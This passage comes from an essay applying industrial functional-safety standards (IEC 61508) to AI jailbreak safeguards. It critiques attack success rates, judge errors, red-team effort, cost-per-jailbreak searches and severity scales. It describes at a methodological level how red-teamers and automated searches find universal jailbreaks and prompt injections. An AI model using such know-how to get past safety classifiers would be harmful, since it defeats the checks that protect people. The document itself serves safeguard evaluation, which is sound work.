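The test also gives α, which determines how fast the success rate grows with more attempts. Suppose α is 0.4 and 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If every request were equally hard, it would be over 99.9%. The growth is slower because requests that still fail after 100 attempts tend to be the harder ones. The 63% calculation did not account for this difference in difficulty.

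Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. This accuracy is useful for one kind of adversary, a script that repeats the same attack procedure without adapting to refusals. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and warn that the fitted values and forecasts may change if the distribution of requests shifts.

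They also found that one attack could have a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar reversal and calls on researchers to relate an attack's performance to the resources it uses. Littlewood and colleagues proposed a similar approach 33 years earlier.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a safe answer by mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating unchanged requests produced an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of reporting at least one jailbreak in 10,000 attempts against a perfect safeguard. A safeguard that really fails at that rate has the same chance of failing at least once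 in 10,000 attempts.

### How long a technique keeps working

None of these methods can assign a probability to a class of technique that does not yet exist. Developers can instead try to limit how long a new technique works. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own classifications of new requests, with no further human labelling. At a setting that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because most jailbreaks in their data changed gradually. A detector that fails to recognise a completely new attack will label it harmless and then train on that incorrect label.

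For such attacks, Piet and colleagues tried combining a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checking whether a model answered them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and flagged more harmless requests, but it caught some new kinds of jailbreak that the retrained detector had missed.

If the shared technique in the earlier example makes up 1% of harmful requests for three days before the developer blocks it, the average failure rate over the year is 0.0001 + (3/365) × 0.009, or about 0.00017, which is within the SIL 3 band. If it lasts 60 days, the average is about 0.0016, in the SIL 2 band. Quicker detection lowers the average, as it does for hidden hardware faults. But while new hardware faults appear at a rate set by physical wear, the rate here depends on how many people are looking for new techniques, how good they are and what they tell each other.

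An annual average can also hide a few dangerous days. With 100 harmful requests an hour, the technique would produce about 65 harmful answers in the three days before the repair. That might be tolerable for minor fraud, but even one answer that could help someone build a biological weapon may be too many.

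## What published jailbreak figures measure

Developers and testers publish attack success rates, hours of expert work, dollars per jailbreak and severity scores, but seldom the probability that a safeguard will fail on a demand. Each published figure depends on what the testers counted, what they divided it by, who chose the inputs and who judged the answers.

| Figure | What testers count | What they divide by | Who chooses the inputs | Who judges success |
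|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark ASR | Harmful requests that got an answer | All requests in the test | The benchmark's designers | Usually an automated judge |
| Expert effort | Hours of work | Jailbreaks found, often only one | The experts, as they go along | The testers |
| Search cost | Dollars spent on queries | Universal jailbreaks found | A program or an expert | An automated judge |
| Rate in ordinary use | Answers that break a policy | All answers sampled | Users | An automated judge |
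| Severity score | Points for one known jailbreak | Nothing | Whoever found the jailbreak | The developer or another assessor |

### Benchmark success rates

MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark, now at version 0.5. Testers give a system a baseline safety grade on a standard set of requests, then apply public, widely known jailbreaks and measure how far the system's performance falls. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap and reports it for each type of hazard and overall.

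The gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers to plain and jailbroken requests measures how much worse it behaves under known attacks, but it does not rank models by safety. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 30% of plain requests and 35% of jailbroken ones, while another goes from 1% to 11%. The first model has the smaller gap but is about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a jailbroken request. Developers can also block public jailbreaks one by one, so the gap may be larger for attacks outside the benchmark.

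Testers also have to decide how many tries each request gets. Single-try scoring uses one answer per request, while best-of-k scoring uses k answers and counts the request as a success if any of them is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of ASRs do not support the conclusions people draw from them, partly because the tests differ in the number of tries. The paper treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, how the harmful requests are distributed and what the attacker is allowed to do. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately.

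One paper they examine compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% generated 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model selected the most promising one. The other method generated one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so these figures do not show which method is better.

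Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of a large comparison of jailbreaks on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The original comparison reported a success rate of 31% for plain requests with one try each, and 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% without a jailbreak by trying each plain request 50 times, with settings that made the answers more varied. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

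Two models with the same single-try rate can have very different best-of-k rates. Suppose that on model A a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, while on model B every request has a 20% chance of success on each try. Both models have a single-try rate of 20%, but model A's best-of-49 rate is also 20%, while model B's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied Llama 2's settings. The average single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as more requests gained a small chance of success.

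Best-of-k figures are still in use. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tracks prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%. On that assumption, Nvidia's model would be more than 100 times as vulnerable per attempt, although the published figures differ by a factor of only about 40.

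Some benchmarks also include requests that are not harmful. In the jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reran, one "harmful" request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. In IEC 61508 terms, a harmless request places no demand on the safeguard, so answering it cannot be a dangerous failure. The benchmark still counted such answers as successful attacks, and the reported success rate for the political category was above 80% on two OpenAI models.

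### Errors by the judge

Suppose that a share α of the answers in a test are really harmful. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of those (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe answers (the false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the ASR the testers should expect is:

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 would produce the lower figure, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 the higher one. The gap arises because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers' judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely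 made that mistake with other models.

With a strong safeguard, nearly all of the expected ASR can come from false alarms. If the true success rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the expected ASR is about 2%, roughly 200 times the true rate. Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α, but they need separate error rates for each model and each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing these error rates and note that jailbreak studies rarely include them.

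### From a success rate to an unbroken record

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers had cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that screens what users send and another that screens the model's answers as it writes them. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples it generated from a written "constitution" that sets out harmful and permitted content.

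This benchmark ASR supports the claim that the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks in that set which would otherwise have succeeded. The 4.4% figure would be in the SIL 1 band if it were a PFD, but Anthropic generated the prompts, and their mix may not resemble what attackers send.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) instead emphasises the result of a search. Red-teamers, who attack a system on behalf of its defenders, spent more than 1,700 hours on the 2026 version of the classifiers. None of their attacks obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that obtained seven such answers would not have changed this result.

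By the effort formula from Littlewood and colleagues, 1,700 hours without such an attack would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 570 hours on average, if every hour had the same chance of producing one. That would be a strong result for a safeguard in public use. The claim also assumes that future attackers will be about as skilled as the red-teamers and will not start from techniques nobody had thought of during the test.

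Cunningham and colleagues also report that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Most of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the figure mainly measures spurious action, where the safeguard acts without a demand. It is weak evidence of how many harmful requests get through.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies reported that this time rose from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours between models released six months apart. The experts choose their own inputs and can change approach after every answer, so the test is closer to a real attack than a fixed benchmark. The result supports a claim about how long one skilled team needed on a particular model.

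If each of those times comes from a single search, they are weak evidence about the size of the improvement, because search times vary widely by chance under the simple effort formula. If both models were equally hard to break, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio between average search times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. Even this range assumes that nobody chose these two models because the contrast between them was so large.

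The time also depends on what the experts are trying to obtain. Davies reported 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He found that models' general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097), and he attributed the gains to engineering. A more capable successor will therefore not necessarily take longer to break. The Institute's team had also broken every system it tested, so its figures show only how quickly safeguards failed.

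In a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* reports that the work took six hours and that a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

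### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness in dollars. The researchers, who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, built a toolkit that combines 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. In July 2026 they compared four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

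Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages for each combination of attack, model and domain:

1. The attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, or 75%. An attack that did so counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

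| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. The model, requests and judge were the same, so the choice of attacks alone made the rate twelve times higher. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it made the rate about 26 times higher.

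The $58 and $278 are the total spent on queries divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies totals of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit. The price also depends on how the attacker is assumed to work. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, it is $24 as a simple average, $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, and $954 for one who skips the screening. Timm and colleagues found that the models ranked the same under different assumptions, so the figures are better for comparing models than for pricing a real attack.

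FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates a result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. In the full study, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random nor the expert-guided search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

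For the two models with no failures, none of the 1,000 randomly drawn attacks was a universal jailbreak. By the arithmetic for tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of all the attacks the toolkit can generate. But 0.3% of 100 million attacks is 300,000, so the sample could have missed a very large number of universal jailbreaks.

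The $14,200 comes from the same bound. If r were 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $14,200. They describe this as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a lower bound on the average, and at that rate an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. The $14,200 figure is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any safeguard.

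Most importantly, r applies only to this attack generator. The bound does not cover attacks made from other building blocks or attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues left for later versions because they take more resources to run. The 500 expert-guided attacks do not extend the bound either, because one person chose them and they are not a random sample.

The automated judge's errors make the 75% threshold harder to reach than it appears. Timm and colleagues checked the judge against 600 answers labelled by people and found that it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers. Under the judge-error formula, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and would usually miss the threshold. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests.

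In biology, the judge missed a third of successful jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. This might help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided search found ten in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and the judge may mostly miss borderline answers rather than clearly harmful ones.

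Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses but argue that they do not affect comparisons between models, because the error rates are similar. The rates are similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The miss rate could not be measured for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because the labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of them after a second review. Human labellers had initially marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, but the second review reclassified all five. Even so, judge errors seem unlikely to explain a difference between 385 and none.

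### GPT-5.6 Sol under two kinds of test

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when it searched in the week of 13 July 2026. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks allowed the model to carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

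Several differences could account for this:

- **Information.** The Institute's experts could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors for harmful content. They also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this.
- **Adaptation.** The experts could learn from each attempt, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance.
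- **Type of task.** FAR.AI scored text answers to direct requests, and some of the Institute's jailbreaks worked across long tasks in which the model uses software tools.
- **Timing.** OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported before FAR.AI ran its tests.

The published results do not show how much each difference contributed. Timing is unlikely to explain everything, since the Institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. FAR.AI's searches found no universal jailbreak, but the Institute found one after six hours of expert work.

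The Institute's results suggest that $14,200 is not the minimum price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's work would cost $2,000. An outsider without the Institute's access would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer. The two sets of results are compatible, because random combinations of known techniques can fail on a model that a skilled person with good feedback can break.

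OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Here the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tasks the model completed with the jailbreak in place and every safeguard running. It is easier to check whether a model completed a task than whether an answer is harmful, so judging errors are less of a concern. The rate was 10% at first and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

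The improvement applies to one attack, which OpenAI had studied while designing those protections. Like Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the retrained Fable 5 classifier, it is evidence that a repair worked against the technique that prompted it. OpenAI thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find.

"Universal" also means different things in these tests. OpenAI's outside red-teamers had to obtain prohibited answers on multiple examples, FAR.AI required 75% of 72 requests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, required all eight. A technique that worked on three-quarters of requests could count as universal under the first two definitions but not the third.

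Counts of known jailbreaks may also omit some that researchers have found but not reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem as well as an interest in solving it.

### Rates in ordinary use

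OpenAI publishes one kind of figure that comes from real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used automated labelling to find answers that broke its policies. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI checked the method by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's actual behaviour, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2.

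This resembles Zhao's proposal to sample from the operational profile, and the denominator comes from users' requests. But the forecast is a rate per answer of any kind, whereas a PFD is a rate per demand. If one request in 1,000 called for a refusal under the harassment policy, 8.6 violations per 100,000 answers could mean failure on up to 8.6% of demands. OpenAI does not give the number of demands. The forecast also describes the model without the additional filters, and it reuses conversations that people had with an older model, so it omits anything attackers would have tried differently on the new one.

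For the filters, OpenAI reports recall, the share of high-risk examples that its monitoring system flags. Overall recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the system missed 5.2% and 19.4% of the examples. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic cases of behaviour it had not yet seen. The system may therefore miss a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests than these figures suggest, but a larger share of requests from people who adapt to it.

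Multiplying the biology figure by the rate at which the model itself fails to refuse does not give a reliable estimate of how often both safeguards fail. On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe responses 5.7% of the time, and 5.7% of 5.2% is about 0.3%, but the two percentages come from different test sets. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they will be less likely to fail together. Still, neither percentage shows how often the monitor misses the requests that the model answers. Only a test of both safeguards on the same requests could measure this.

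### Severity scales

A severity score describes a jailbreak that someone has already found. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
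- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if it gives attackers no new capability. Otherwise, they add its scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't quickly block the technique, or if the technique is more dangerous when combined with another open problem. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

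The scale accounts for capability gain, which FAR.AI's count leaves out. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but did not directly check that they were accurate or would help an attacker do anything new. One of their universal jailbreaks could therefore work across many requests but have a low capability gain. Conversely, a narrow technique that revealed one critical flaw in widely used software would not meet their 75% threshold, but Anthropic's assessors could raise its level for that flaw alone.

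Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for grading jailbreaks. Business Standard's *Explained* describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it grades four components from zero to three: capability gain and scope, which make up "severity", and ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which make up "likelihood". The combined rating runs from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

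Engineers who assess a hazard under IEC 61508 ask how often the harmful event would occur and how bad it would be. The Forum's "likelihood" grade covers how easily people could find and use a known technique. This affects how often they will use it, but the grade is not a probability or a number of attacks per year. Neither scale estimates how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, so a model with no rated jailbreaks might have strong safeguards or might have had little testing.

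The Forum's baseline for capability gain changes as other tools improve, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. A score can also change while the model and the other tools stay the same. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score as soon as someone makes it public.

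## What process-based assurance of refusal training and classifiers would require

A success rate or a severity score describes how a safeguard performed in a particular test. An IEC 61508 assessor would also ask how the developer specified, built and checked the safeguard, because that work is the main basis for a systematic capability grade. Part 3 of the standard sets out the steps for software, and IEC (2010) grades the techniques for each step by the systematic capability required. AI developers do something comparable at each step, although the steps were not designed for language models. The table follows the order of steps in IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition and puts later changes and independent assessment at the end.

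| Step | Refusal-trained model | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Rules on which requests to refuse and how much help an answer may contain | Categories of text to block, with limits on missed harm and on blocked harmless text |
| Validation plan | Test requests, attackers' resources and pass mark, all chosen before training | The same, plus the threshold to test |
| Design | Base model, training examples, method of rewarding refusals | Which text the classifier sees, its training examples, what happens if it does not respond |
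| Implementation | The training run | The training run and the code that blocks or releases text |
| Verification | Checks of labels against the policy and of each trained version | The same, plus code review |
| Validation | Attacks on the complete service with unseen requests and techniques | The same, plus tests of the classifier alone |
| Modification | Retest after any further training | Retest after retraining or a change of threshold |
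| Functional safety assessment | Independent people judge whether the evidence supports the safety claim | The same |

### The content policy as a specification

The requirement for the pressure valve gives a pressure and a time, so anyone with a gauge and a stopwatch can check it. A policy that forbids "help with biological weapons" leaves much more to the reader's judgment. An assessor would look for rules clear enough that two people judging the same answer would reach the same verdict, with worked examples for borderline cases. Each version of the policy would also need a number and a date.

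Even specialists find such rules hard to write. For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues wanted 180 technical requests that would be harmful whatever purpose the user gave. Two outside experts rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, how much harm it could do, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives than about the other fields, because a harmful procedure may also have an educational or industrial use. A developer writing a policy for those two fields should expect more disputes about whether an answer was a failure.

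The policy should also start from possible harms. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates system requirements, which express what the makers want, from safety requirements, which limit the harm a system may do. For a self-driving car, a system requirement is to be in the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse the two when they treat a model as safe because it matches their intentions. For a biology safeguard, "refuse whatever breaks our usage policy" only restates an intention. Developers doing a hazard analysis would first list the ways an answer could help someone cause an outbreak, then derive rules from that list, so that each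 rule is linked to a hazard and a test.

The next step in Part 3 is to plan the validation, before design begins. A developer that waits until it has the results can choose a definition of "universal jailbreak" that its safeguard withstands.

### Training data in place of source code

Conventional development produces code that a colleague can read. For a learned safeguard, the closest equivalent is the training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a draft standard for AI in vehicles, already has a separate clause on data.

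For each training example, an assessor would want to know where it came from, who or what labelled it, and which version of the policy the labeller used. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled examples and changes its rule on gene editing. With these records, it can find and relabel the 3,000 examples that the change affects. Otherwise the old labels stay in the data, and the next model learns from two conflicting rules.

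Records of where data came from also show whether the training data and the tests underrepresent the same types of request. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of their test requests and to supply the answers from which they built their scoring rubrics. Outside experts reviewed half of the 360 requests. If a developer trained a classifier on examples from the same model, any type of request that the model rarely produces would be scarce in both the training data and the test.

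A classifier also needs ordinary code to pass it text and act on its score, and Part 3 applies to that code with little adaptation. According to IEC, the third edition moves software failure analysis into the architectural design phase. Engineers would then decide early whether the service releases or withholds text when the classifier is overloaded, when a conversation is too long for it to read in full, or when a request arrives as an image.

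### Automated judges as development tools

Part 3 sets requirements for support tools, which help engineers develop a product but do not run in it. The 2010 edition grades these tools by the damage they can do. A faulty test program may fail to reveal an error, while a faulty compiler, which turns source code into a program, can put an error into the product. A judge that only scores red-team results resembles the test program. If the developer also uses it to label training data or reward refusals, it resembles the compiler, because its mistakes become part of the safeguard. Annex H of the third edition covers confidence in these tools, and the evidence can come from a tool's development or its history of use.

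FAR.AI's check of its judge shows what qualification might involve. The judge's three automated scorers rate how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a jailbreak only if it passes all three. Five members of FAR.AI's red team agreed on criteria using ten shared examples and then labelled 600 answers. A second person relabelled a fifth of the answers, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge matched the final labels on 89% of answers.

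An assessor would question how Timm and colleagues settled disagreements between the judge and the human labeller. They re-examined only the answers on which the two differed, so the review could raise the agreement figure but never lower it. An answer that both had misjudged kept its wrong label. The labellers were also not specialists in the subjects.

The sample was small for individual fields. In a preliminary breakdown, the judge missed 21 of 61 jailbreaks in biology, which puts the true miss rate between about 24% and 47%. Estimating that rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 labelled jailbreaks in biology alone. The check would also need repeating after any update to GPT-5.4-mini, the commercial model that runs the scorers.

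### Verification, validation and later changes

Verification checks whether each step achieved what it was supposed to. For a classifier, two biologists might check a sample of labels against the policy, or an engineer might confirm that every rule has training examples. Validation is the final check on the finished system, which here means attacking the complete service.

Validation requires requests and techniques that the developer has not used in training, because reusing even some requests can distort the result. In FAR.AI's search, the final 72 requests included the 32 on which an attack had already done well, so the final success rate somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness. This matters little in a search for jailbreaks, but a developer who tuned a safeguard on 32 requests and then reported its results on all 72 would overstate the safeguard's strength.

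Khlaaf objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers usually mean probing a model for harmful answers, which she considers closer to boundary or stress testing. A full validation would include both kinds of test, since slow repairs raise the failure rate.

The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately. Tests of a consumer chat app would not validate the safeguards on the API that other companies use.

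The third edition adds requirements on regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after a change to catch faults that the change has introduced or brought back. Timm and colleagues similarly recommend turning each jailbreak that red-teamers discover into a template for future tests. But a template no longer counts as unseen once the developer has trained on it. The developer therefore needs one collection of known attacks for regression testing and a separate collection for validation, which it has to keep replacing.

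### Independent assessors

Part 1 of the third edition adds minimum levels of independence, which IEC's 2025 draft sets out in separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. An auditor checks whether people followed the planned procedures, while an assessor judges whether the result is safe enough. The existing standard distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. A colleague from another team might be independent enough to check a classifier that blocks minor fraud, but an outside organisation seems more appropriate for one that blocks help with biological weapons.

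An independent assessor also needs adequate access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often have limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. Someone who can only send prompts through a public interface may be independent but cannot carry out a functional safety assessment, which would require the policy's earlier versions, the labelling records, the failed tests and interviews with the people who did the work. The third edition of IEC 61508 also has more detailed requirements on competence, according to IEC, and a team assessing a biology classifier would need to understand both biology and machine learning.

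### An illustrative technique table

The next table illustrates how someone might grade techniques for a classifier against biological misuse. No standards body has proposed this grading. Level 1 might suit a model that gives little help beyond a textbook, and level 4 might suit one that could guide an untrained person through most of the work. The abbreviations come from the standard and run from M (mandatory) down to NR (not recommended).

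| Technique | Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy with borderline cases, reviewed by biologists | Requirements | HR | HR | M | M |
| Links from each rule to training examples and tests | Verification | R | HR | M | M |
| Origin and label history of each training example | Design | R | HR | HR | M |
| Review of the code that blocks or releases text | Verification | HR | HR | M | M |
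| Automated judge checked against human labels | Verification | R | HR | M | M |
| Rerun of known jailbreaks after every change | Modification | HR | M | M | M |
| Attacks by experts who know the policy and can adapt | Validation | – | R | HR | M |
| Assessment by an outside organisation with access to records | Assessment | – | R | HR | M |
| Reliance on a service record without known failures | Validation | R | R | – | NR |

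Each row would also need a description of low and high effectiveness, as in the standard's tables. For the judge, low effectiveness might mean using 60 harmful answers labelled by the developer's red team, and high effectiveness might mean using 350 labelled by biologists. A clean service record counts for less at higher levels because capable attackers may not have tried, or successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

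The grades are value judgements, as Redmill said of the processes chosen for each SIL, and there is little evidence for improving them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about an ideal combination of safeguards, because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still a research problem. GovAI recommends stricter requirements as a model offers more biological help, and sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging a deployment against different kinds of attacker. These levels are the nearest published equivalent to SILs for safeguards. But GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover the model and not all the other parts, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

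A developer can also reduce the demands on the classifier. The Forum's taxonomy includes capability limitation, such as filtering the training data so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. In IEC 61508 terms, this removes the hazard through design. If it worked, the classifier might need a lower safety integrity level.

### Does rigour reduce faults in a learned model?

All of this assumes that rigorous work produces fewer faults. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 bases its requirements for avoiding systematic faults on industrial experience and judgement. It states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows developers who meet all the requirements to claim that a safety function has achieved its target.

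For conventional code, there is at least a clear reason to expect rigour to help, because a reviewer can read the code. Suppose the specification requires a valve to open at 2.6 bar and a programmer types 26. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line of code and find the mistake by inspection. Correcting the line removes the fault at every pressure. Ladkin's complaint that nobody has reliably demonstrated a link between process and quality still applies.

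Training breaks this chain because a developer can trace a rule to the examples that illustrate it, but cannot trace those examples to particular parameters and read off what the model learned. Khlaaf mainly objects that the design of a learned model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She adds that static analysis (checking code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing do not transfer to such models, and that equivalents were missing or unfinished when she wrote. Following the techniques in IEC 61508 would therefore not be enough to remove failures.

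Khlaaf would extend formal methods to the history of the data and define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions the makers designed the system for. She would assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, much as aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against stated requirements. This approach suits a biology classifier better than refusal training because the classifier's task is narrower. Defining the domain mainly limits what the classifier must recognise, since attackers can still send it anything.

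One reply is that process evidence can still rule out known faults. Khlaaf accepts this in part for the software around a model, citing research in which an invalid numerical value, NaN ("not a number"), caused uncontrolled acceleration. A classifier could have a similar fault. If its code blocks text only when the score is above 0.5, it would release text with a NaN score, because in most programming languages such a comparison with NaN is false. A reviewer could find the fault by reading one line and fix it by having the code release text only if the score is 0.5 or lower.

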